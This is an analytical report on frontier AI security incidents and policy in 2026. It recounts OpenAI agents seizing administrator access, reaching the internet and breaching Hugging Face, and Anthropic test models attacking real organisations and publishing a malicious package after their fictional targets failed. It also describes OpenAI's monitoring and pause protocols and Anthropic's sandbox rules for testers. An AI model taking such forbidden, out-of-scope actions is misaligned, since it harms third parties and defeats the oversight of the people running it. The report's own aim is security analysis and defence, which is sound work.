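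The exposure inside OpenAI was also serious. On 19 July, agents took full control of a machine in the research environment and moved from there to others. In a separate run the same day, agents using a different unreleased model gained administrator control of a group of cloud machines. They obtained access tokens for OpenAI's cloud store of passwords and keys, its cloud permissions service, and the system that automatically builds and tests code for the research environment. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal research systems to the internet.

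OpenAI says none of this affected customer data or its products. The introduction to its report includes no similar assurance about model weights. The agents were trying to complete their tests, so there is no reason to think they were looking for weights. But a human intruder with the same tokens might have tried to reach the weights. Success would have depended on what the tokens allowed and how OpenAI had separated the weights from the rest of the research environment.

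The slow response may be more worrying than the break-in. OpenAI had several earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and removed the shared login, and similar tests resumed on 7 July.
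- By 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The agents had first gained administrator access on 26 June, more than three weeks earlier.

Human intruders could benefit from the same confusion. Security staff at a company that tests hacking models every day may reasonably assume that an unexplained scan of their network is part of a test, whereas staff at most companies would treat it as an attack. The clean-up also missed material that earlier agents had left behind, which the second group of agents used to regain administrator access on 19 July. An outsider who found that material might have been able to gain the same access.

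Most of this comes from OpenAI, which had the records and published an unusually detailed account. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. METR's investigators, who took no payment, worked at OpenAI for six days but concentrated on the attack on Hugging Face. Their work did not cover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the part that matters most here, so there is much less independent evidence about it. *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reports that models in separate experiments exchanged exploits and repeatedly compromised OpenAI systems.

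### The controls OpenAI added

OpenAI changed its research systems in August because of the July incidents and the first evidence that Astra might be a Critical cyber risk. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. The rules included isolated test environments, limits on the model's network access and tools, and encryption of the weights.

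The pause soon widened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. The halt covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. After it ended, many Astra jobs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold.

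Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already committed to pausing development if a model reached the Critical threshold, until the company could work out further protections.

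The new rules require stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. They are also meant to stop an intruder who takes over one job or supporting service from using it to reach the internet or another internal network. In July, a single shared service had given the agents access to both. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, much as Anthropic did.

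OpenAI also monitors much more of what its models do. Detectors inspect Astra's internal activity whenever it uses tools, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

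OpenAI says this system would have caught the July activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length. But an attack is easy to recognise after a month of studying it, and in July people saw several of the signs and decided not to act. The rule that work stops unless staff can rule out a problem is probably at least as important as the detectors.

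These controls mainly target models. Isolation and blocked connections would also hinder a person trying to steal data from the research machines, but monitoring a model's reasoning would not detect someone who had logged in as an engineer and was copying files.

The Hacktron researchers got into staff accounts in September, the month OpenAI released Astra. As with Cathedral at Anthropic, they got in through a part of the company that the research controls were not mainly designed to protect.

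### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for judging this kind of security. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep away from its weights. The attacker resources in the table are upper limits for a single operation.

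| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
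| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND wrote these descriptions before vulnerability-finding models could do much of an attacker's work. Three people at Hacktron needed less than three days to reach OpenAI's code with Claude's help. If models save attackers this much labour, a group with the staff and budget of a level 3 attacker may now be capable of something closer to a level 4 operation. The levels remain useful because defenders also have the models, but a developer that met a level in 2024 could not assume that it still met that level in 2026 without further work.

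Neither Anthropic's August account of its hardening nor OpenAI's gives a RAND level. Anthropic's clearest earlier statement dates from May 2025, when it adopted its "ASL-3" security standard for Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect weights from criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not from state-backed operations or sophisticated insiders. That corresponds roughly to level 3 without its hardest insider cases. Anthropic's work since April 2026 has probably improved on this, because the company did it with well-resourced attackers in mind, but it is not clear by how much.

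OpenAI's security level is harder to judge. The July incidents suggest that parts of its research environment were below level 3 at the time, because agents held administrator control of a shared service for more than a week. OpenAI later rebuilt or replaced much of that environment. The agents also started inside, on machines OpenAI had given them, whereas most of the attackers RAND considers start with no access.

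Google's early publications about its own cyber models mainly describe what the models can find and repair. They cover Big Sleep, an agent that searches for unknown flaws, and CodeMender, which also writes fixes. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security in line with RAND's level 2 for a model that substantially helps with serious cyberattacks. Google's actual security may be better or worse than this recommendation. Level 2 looks too low for a model like Mythos or Astra, which a criminal group would have good reason to steal.

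The two outside tests can't settle any of these ratings, because RAND's levels concern the security of the weights. If business systems counted, Cathedral's success would suggest a rating of about 2, since a criminal group could presumably have found the same flaws. A company could well have mediocre security around its sales software and much better security around its weights. But that may require the weights to be several steps away from the sales software, since a patient attacker can use each system to get into the next.

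Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. A developer would have to keep the weights on completely isolated networks, physically cap how much data could leave, and use special hardware that lets people run the model but not copy it. It would also have to vet its staff and suppliers closely enough to stop a foreign government from placing someone inside.

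Much of this conflicts with how AI companies work. Researchers want to change and test a model several times a day, and many of their tools come from outside suppliers. OpenAI acknowledges that even its August measures brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and level 5 would require far more.

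## What changes when a partner, contractor or outside tester is breached?

A developer has to trust the outside organisations that use, host or test its models, however good its own security is. An intruder who breaks into one of them will usually find less than at the developer. But some of these organisations have weaker security, and the developer may not hear of a breach until long afterwards.

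### What each outside organisation holds

| Organisation | What it has | Main loss in a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Use of the model, its own source code and findings | Unfixed flaws in its products |
| Cloud company that hosts the model | Possibly the weights | Possibly a copy of the model |
| Security tester | Models with safeguards reduced, sometimes before release | Use of a model that refuses less |
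| Triage firm, which checks findings | Flaws in other people's software | Unfixed flaws in many makers' products |
| Contractor | Logins and knowledge of the developer's systems | A way to reach the other assets |

The cloud companies are the hardest to assess. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, partners could use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own API or through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These three companies therefore probably have the weights in their data centres, but Anthropic's description of the service doesn't give the location or explain who controls the servers. All three also use Mythos on their own software products, so one break-in could expose more than one kind of asset.

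Contractors usually hold the least, but a contractor's login was enough for the Discord group, with some help from the data stolen from Mercor.

Anthropic's first agreements with partners kept findings confidential because partners worried that attackers would target them, as Babu reported for Reuters. Anthropic later relaxed the rule, and partners may now share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers and the media, according to Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos*. They must still disclose flaws responsibly. Sharing helps other companies fix the same flaw sooner, but the findings can also leak from any recipient.

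Anthropic also holds some of its partners' findings. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so a breach of Anthropic could expose a month of a partner's work with the model. Anthropic plans to offer a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own machines, which would move this risk to the customer.

### The growth of Project Glasswing

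Project Glasswing began in April with 11 named partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic extended it to about 150 more in over 15 countries. These included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access (*Anthropic's Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic declined to name the new members (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026), which gives attackers one less list of targets.

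The US export controls interrupted this growth ten days later. About 100 organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, and the government lifted the remaining controls a few days later, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Some partners seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview throughout. But Techzine reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, learned it could no longer have access after being invited to join.

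In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites security teams to apply for the tier that suits their work, and every tier includes Mythos. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating attacks and checking whether reported flaws are real. Independent researchers and other individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access also covers authorised simulated attacks and is open only to organisations. A thief with a stolen Defense login should therefore face more safeguards than one with a Red Team login.

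The June total of 200 is out of date and probably too low. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, so it will get harder to protect those tools just by choosing users carefully.

### The Cisco breach of March 2026

Cisco makes much of the equipment that carries traffic on company networks. In March 2026, attackers reportedly got into the systems where its engineers build and test software, using credentials stolen through Trivy, a free tool that checks software for known flaws. Criminals had tampered with Trivy so that it collected passwords and keys from the machines it ran on.

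Most of the details of the Cisco breach come from BleepingComputer, a security news site citing anonymous sources. According to teiss' summary, *Cisco breach linked to supply chain attack exposes source code*, the attackers reached dozens of devices, including developers' workstations, and copied more than 300 code repositories. These held code for Cisco's AI products and unreleased products. Some of the code belonged to customers, including banks and US government agencies. The attackers also took several keys to Amazon's cloud service and used them in a small number of Cisco's accounts. Cisco's security teams contained the breach, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials on a large scale.

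heise online's *Cybercriminals steal source code from Cisco and its customers* traces the credentials to LiteLLM, the tool behind the Mercor theft, instead of Trivy. It draws on the same BleepingComputer report as the outlets that name Trivy, so it may have confused the two. Google attributes both compromises to the same group, TeamPCP, according to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*. A gang called ShinyHunters also claimed to have more than three million of Cisco's customer records, but nobody had verified this by 8 April, and the gang's deadline for payment had passed without any sign of publication.

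Tech Newsday's *Cisco breach exposes 300+ repos after supply chain attack* (2026) reported the theft on 1 April, six days before Anthropic named Cisco as a Glasswing partner. There is no evidence that the attackers stole access to Mythos or anything the model had found. The breach is still relevant because attackers got into Cisco's development systems even though the company sells security products and has a large security staff.

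### The same intrusion at an active partner

Suppose that attackers got this far into a partner that had spent several months scanning its products with Mythos.

They might then leave with both the source code and a list of its flaws. A thief with both can go straight to the faulty line, run the attached test case and start work on an exploit. With only the code, the thief would first have to search it with a model and sort out the false alarms, and with only the list, they would have to find each flaw in the finished product, which is slow if the maker keeps its code secret. If the partner had scanned its customers' code, the thief would have the flaws in that code too.

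Attackers might also be able to use the model. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check new code before they release it. If these checks run automatically, the build system needs a credential for the model, and a tampered scanner may be able to read it. heise online reports that the malware in LiteLLM looked for cloud keys, database passwords and environment variables, which are settings where programmers often put API keys. If a partner uses Mythos through Amazon, an Amazon key of the kind stolen from Cisco might also give the thief access to the model.

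The attackers could do a third kind of damage without using the model. If they control a build system, they may be able to alter the software before it reaches customers, as TeamPCP did with Trivy.

A partner can limit these losses by storing its findings away from its code and running its scans on separate machines. Anthropic is also giving Defense Access users until 15 December to stop using API keys and adopt a second login step that resists phishing, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of the October rules. Collecting keys to try later from another computer should then be much less useful. The change would do less against an intruder who stays on an approved machine and uses the partner's session.

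### The misconfigured tests at Irregular

A partner can also weaken a developer's security by mistake, with no intruder. Irregular, the company that tested Astra, also builds hacking tests for Anthropic. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models taking these tests had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

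In each exercise, a model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used the company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

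The models got in with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. Anthropic found the cases only when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

That review missed some transcripts. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 in a test built by the same partner and went unnoticed for about seven months. The runs in the four incidents each took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person or program watching live would have had plenty of time to stop them.

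The open connection did not give outsiders access to the models, and Anthropic says the test machines could not reach its sensitive internal systems or customer data. But an intruder who got into the test environment some other way would have found models running without their usual safeguards and an easy way to send data out of an environment Anthropic believed was sealed.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. In September it withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about possible harm. A partner's configuration therefore matters more, because such a model may use any gap it finds.

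Testers do not always want a sealed environment, though. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### What Anthropic now requires of testers

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July discovery. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic published on 31 August:

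- Run tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. It should connect only to the model's API, and the API keys should stay outside it.
- Check the configuration before every test. Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task is possible, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.
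- Tell the model what it may and may not do. "You should not access the internet" is a better instruction than a claim that it has no access.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, and end the test if it goes out of bounds.

The first two practices would probably have prevented the July incidents. Keeping the keys outside the sandbox also protects against human intruders, because someone who takes over the sandbox cannot copy a key and use it elsewhere. The other practices mainly restrain the model and would not protect a tester's reports or a contractor's laptop.

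Much depends on whether anyone checks that testers follow the rules. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks on its vendors, but a written commitment would not have been enough in July, when both companies misunderstood the environment's setup. An automatic test that tries to reach the internet before each run would have been more useful.

Anthropic also promised companion practices for partners that use Mythos 5, because their version runs without cyber safeguards as well. These partners need different rules because a bank or software maker has to connect the model to the code and systems it wants to protect, while a tester can often work in an isolated environment.

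### The chance that at least one partner is breached

If each of n organisations holding the model has the same chance p of a breach in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, this is about 39% for 50 organisations and 87% for 200.

The 1% is invented and a breach need not reach the model, so these numbers do not establish that Glasswing's expansion made a serious leak very likely. If only one breach in ten reaches the model or the unfixed flaws, the chance of a serious loss among 200 partners falls from 87% to 18%. But a 1% annual chance means each company is breached about once a century, which is optimistic for large companies that attackers target constantly. If the annual chance of any breach is 10% and one in ten is serious, the chance of a serious loss is 87% again.

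Some partners are also more likely to be breached than others. If 190 of the 200 have a 0.5% chance of a breach and the other ten have a 10.5% chance, the average is still 1%, and the chance of at least one breach is still about 87%. But the ten weakest partners account for more than half of the expected breaches, and removing them would lower the chance of at least one to 61%. Strict security requirements for the weakest applicants may therefore do more good than a limit on the total number of partners. The requirements should be strictest for organisations whose breach would expose the most, since a triage firm may hold details of flaws in hundreds of products and a small software maker only those in its own.

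The assumption of independence is probably the least realistic. The security company Mandiant counted more than 1,000 online business systems compromised in TeamPCP's campaign, which reached both Cisco and Mercor. Companies that take security seriously may be especially likely to run the same scanners, and those scanners often have access to their most sensitive code.

At the other extreme, suppose that an attacker could breach the 200 partners only through one tool they all used, and that the tool had a 1% chance of being compromised each year. The chance of any breach in a given year would be only 1%, but all 200 partners would be breached together. Over many years, this would still average two breached partners a year, as in the independent case. A developer could cancel two partners' keys and help them work out what they had lost, but it would struggle to do this for 200 at once, while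 software makers tried to fix all the exposed flaws in the same week. The real risk lies between these extremes, so a developer needs to know which tools its partners share as well as how many partners it has.

### How partners reduce what a leak can expose

The calculation also leaves out that partners fix flaws, which is the reason for having them. A software maker has the source code, the engineers and the authority to release an update. Anthropic can only report a flaw in somebody else's product and wait for the maker to fix it.

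The number of known but unfixed flaws at a partner is roughly the number it finds each week multiplied by the number of weeks it takes to fix each one. If a partner finds 20 serious flaws a week and takes eight weeks to fix each, a thief could find about 160 at any time. Cutting the repair time to two weeks would reduce that to about 40. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to both find and patch flaws, which should shorten the repair time. Using it to check new code before release also stops some flaws from reaching customers.

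Excluding partners would reduce the number of places a leak could start, but it would leave the flaws in the software. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, made this argument about the June export controls, telling Nextgov that they restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". He overlooks that a thief could steal one of those organisations' access. His argument is still a good one for admitting companies such as Mozilla, which fix their flaws quickly. It is weaker for a partner that finds flaws faster than it can repair them, because its backlog of unrepaired flaws gives a thief more to steal.

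Some organisations can benefit from the model without direct access to it. In August, Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers never interact with the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. An intruder who takes over a customer's account could still read about the flaws in that customer's code, but would find it much harder to use the model against anyone else. The company that runs the product still needs access to the model, and a break-in there could expose the findings about all its customers' code.

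## What can be undone after a breach, and who must be told?

A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes and replace its internal passwords within days, but it can't get back a stolen list of flaws or copy of the weights. After those thefts, software makers and their users have to do most of the useful work, and they can't start until somebody tells them, which the law mostly doesn't require anyone to do.

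### Keys, passwords and weights

Cancelling a key may not remove a thief who is already logged in. Many services issue a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires, so the developer also has to end open sessions and stop any jobs the thief started. If the key's owner reaches the model through a cloud company, that company has to do the same.

Internal credentials take longer to replace, mainly because a company has so many of them and programs that rely on an old password stop working when it changes. If staff replace passwords while the intruder still controls a machine, the intruder can also read the new ones. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after staff removed a compromised shared login. Cisco took the safer approach of rebuilding the affected machines as well as replacing credentials.

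If the model's weights are stolen, the developer cannot revoke the thief's access to them. It can ask cloud companies to look for a customer running the model, which might catch a criminal group that rents its chips but not a government with its own data centres. It can also use its own copy of the model to search the most important software for the flaws the thief is likely to find. This is worth doing, but every flaw it finds adds to the backlog that maintainers are already struggling with.

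### If someone steals 1,000 unpatched flaws

After a findings store is stolen, the developer has to choose between telling every affected software maker immediately and keeping to its normal reporting schedule. A hypothetical store of 1,000 serious, confirmed, unreported flaws, much smaller than Anthropic's real stock, illustrates the stakes.

The 1,000 flaws would affect about 143 projects at seven flaws per project, roughly the average in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day between May and November. At that pace, it would need about seven weeks to report all the flaws, sending each project about one report a week. Each patch would take two weeks, the average Anthropic gave in May for serious flaws.

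The result depends on whether maintainers can work on several flaws at the same time.

| Maintainers' capacity | Developer tells everyone at once | Developer keeps to its schedule |
|---|---|---|
| All seven flaws in parallel | Average wait 2 weeks, last patch in week 2 | Average wait 5 weeks, last patch in week 8 |
| One flaw at a time | Average wait 8 weeks, last patch in week 14 | Average wait 8 weeks, last patch in week 14 |

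Telling everyone at once therefore helps a great deal where maintainers have spare capacity, as Mozilla seems to, but it doesn't shorten the average wait where they don't. Even an overworked maintainer gains something from having all seven reports, because they can fix the worst flaw first. On the normal schedule, the report of that flaw might not arrive until the seventh week.

All these times are probably underestimates. The two-week average presumably leaves out the slowest patches, since most of the reported flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published it. Users also need time to install a patch after it is released.

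Sending everything at once also creates a problem with deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them. Maintainers who fix one flaw at a time would have patched about 286 of the 1,000 by then. Publishing the other 714 would give every attacker what only the thief had before. Anthropic's standard 14-day extension would still leave about 571 unpatched. A developer in this position would have to suspend its deadlines, at least for maintainers who are making progress.

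The other objection to telling everyone is that several hundred more people would know about unfixed flaws, and some of them may have insecure email. I think this objection is weaker, because most of those people would learn about the flaws within seven weeks anyway. A developer whose findings store has just been breached also can't argue that the flaws are safer there. Publicly naming the projects would be much riskier, for the same reason that the early news of the PHP flaws was risky.

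The best response is probably for the developer to sort the stored flaws before reporting them. On the first day, it would report flaws with finished exploits and flaws in widely used software that an attacker can reach over the internet. It would privately tell the other maintainers how many reports to expect and let them decide how quickly to receive them.

It could also pay for help. If each patch took one person two full weeks, 1,000 patches would take 2,000 weeks of work, and finishing in a month would require about 500 people. The real number should be lower because the two weeks include waiting time, but most of those people would need to know the code already.

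### How a developer can tell what was taken

A developer that is unsure whether the thief copied the store faces a harder choice, because telling 143 projects about a theft that never happened can also do harm. The main evidence is in the logs. A good log records who opened which file, when, and from which machine. Anthropic's May advice to defenders includes keeping comprehensive logs, but they are only useful if the intruder can't change them. An intruder with administrator control can often delete entries, unless the system immediately sends copies to a separate machine under different control. Someone who copies a whole database from a backup may leave only a single entry for one large file, which doesn't show which records they read.

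Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a new system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This keeps customers' exchanges with the model away from an intruder at Anthropic. But if a thief uses a customer's key, Anthropic has no transcript showing which flaws the model found, and must rely on the customer's records and whatever the monitoring caught.

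Canary records can help show whether someone read the store. A canary is a false entry that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. It might describe an invented flaw and include a web address or password that alerts the developer when somebody tries it. If 100 of a store's 10,000 records are canaries, a thief who opens 300 at random has about a 95% chance of opening at least one. A thief who opens only 20 has an 18% chance, so canaries should look like the most valuable records. An alert is strong evidence that someone read the store, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because a careful thief may open a canary without trying the address or password.

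Companies often announce after a breach that they have "no evidence" of access to something important. How reassuring this is depends on how likely they were to find evidence if the access had happened. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance of a theft at 20%, then finds no sign of one in its logs. If the logs would reveal 90% of thefts, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would reveal only 30%, it falls to about 15%. Microsoft's search for misuse of the flaws stolen from it in 2013 was probably closer to the second case. Anthropic's monitoring flagged only some of Cathedral's activity, so a lack of alerts from it would not rule out another intruder.

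To show that the intruder did not access the files, the developer would need either complete logs for the whole period, stored out of the intruder's reach, or proof that the intruder's account had no way to access the files.

### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

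Unauthorised access to the weights, or theft of them, counts as an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If someone stole a complete copy of a developer's best model, the developer would have no duty under this part of the law to report it until somebody was hurt. The 24-hour rule doesn't change this, because it too applies only to events that meet the definition of an incident.

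Another part of the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But for a cyberattack to count, the model must have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A thief who directs the model closely may therefore cause that much harm without meeting the definition. An attack with stolen findings is even less likely to meet it, because the thief may not use the model at all.

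*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The theft of model weights is an obvious type of incident to start with.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it has the same gaps, but it gives developers less time to report. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a report within 72 hours of the developer having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million.

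The act is not yet in force. Its text sets the effective date at 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) instead gives the date as November, when registration opened. The state office that receives the reports can add requirements, but the injury condition is in the act itself, so removing it would probably take a new law.

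Both states keep incident reports out of public records. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending the reports to other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials learn of more incidents, but it still wouldn't alert maintainers when the stolen files include flaws in their software.

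### The European rules

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's code for general-purpose AI, treats weight theft much more seriously. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt, and the definition of such a breach explicitly includes the exfiltration of weights. The five days start when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The limit is two days if the model's involvement leads to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

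The first report must include the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The code is voluntary, but Anthropic and OpenAI both signed it in 2025. Companies can use it as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) says that the act's rules for these models began to apply in August 2025 and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

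The code probably covers stolen API access if the thief uses the model in a serious cyberattack. The Discord group's websites probably would not have qualified. A stolen findings store is the hardest case because the model's involvement must have led to the breach "directly or indirectly", and a lawyer could argue either way if the model wrote the files but was not involved in their theft.

Since 11 September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic,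 2026) confirmed that the single online platform for these reports was running in September.

ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines active exploitation as use of a flaw by a malicious actor without the system owner's permission, supported by reliable evidence. Stealing a report about a flaw doesn't meet that definition. If a thief took the 1,000 flaws in the earlier example, no maker would have to report any of them under this rule until it learned of an attack. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, it doesn't matter how the maker learns of the attack, so a customer's complaint or a news story starts the reporting period.

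Software makers must also report severe incidents, including those that could lead to malicious code running on users' systems. This rule may well apply to a maker that loses exploits for its own product, but it probably doesn't apply to an AI developer that loses the same exploits for somebody else's product. The act is meant to let anyone report flaws and near misses voluntarily, so the developer could still use the platform to warn the authorities.

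| Rule | Stolen API access | Stolen findings store | Stolen weights | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only after a catastrophe, and perhaps not then | Almost certainly not | Only if someone dies or is injured | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Probably, if used in a serious attack | Unclear | Yes | 5 days |
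| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | The software maker must report once attackers use a flaw, and perhaps when it loses its own exploits | No | 24 hours |

None of these rules requires an AI developer to tell a maintainer that someone has stolen a report of a flaw in the maintainer's program. This is the most important gap, because the maintainer is the person who can fix the flaw. Privacy laws may require a company to report stolen personal data, but a description of a software flaw isn't personal data.

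More reporting also gives attackers more places to steal details of flaws from. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the EU's register of exploited flaws "an extraordinary target". ENISA's reporting form reduces this danger considerably by collecting details in stages. The early warning has to name the product but not explain the flaw, the 72-hour notice gives only the flaw's general nature, and the full description is due after a fix exists. National authorities can also delay sharing a report in exceptional cases.

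### What Congress asked Anthropic

No federal law clearly covered the July test incidents, so members of Congress had to ask for information. In a letter dated 10 August, Representative Casar (2026) and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic how many previously unknown vulnerabilities its models had found during the incidents and their evaluations. They also asked whether Anthropic had told the software's maintainers and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), whether each flaw had a patch, and whether other users were still exposed.

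Anthropic had already said that the models exploited no unknown flaws in the incidents. The question was therefore more useful when applied to evaluations in general, which can add to the findings store even when nobody intends to scan real software.

In the letter, the members also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action by the models and, if so, on what basis. They requested the logs and asked which internal rules determine when Anthropic tells affected companies, the police or other governments. They set a deadline of 24 August, but could not compel an answer with a letter of this kind.

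After Anthropic replied, Representative Casar acknowledged "some information" from OpenAI and Anthropic but judged that neither had been open enough (*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2 September 2026). The question about completeness was warranted, because later that month Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which its first review had missed.

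The White House was imposing a reporting requirement after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 9 October 2026). Congress has considered a bill from June that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026). Officials would learn from a capability report that a model can write exploits, which is useful before a theft, but they wouldn't learn from it that a theft had happened.

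A federal law could also weaken the state rules. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a leaked draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, but Anthropic later said it would rewrite that wording.

### Auditors and shared alerts

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms less favourably, as an instruction to "police yourselves".

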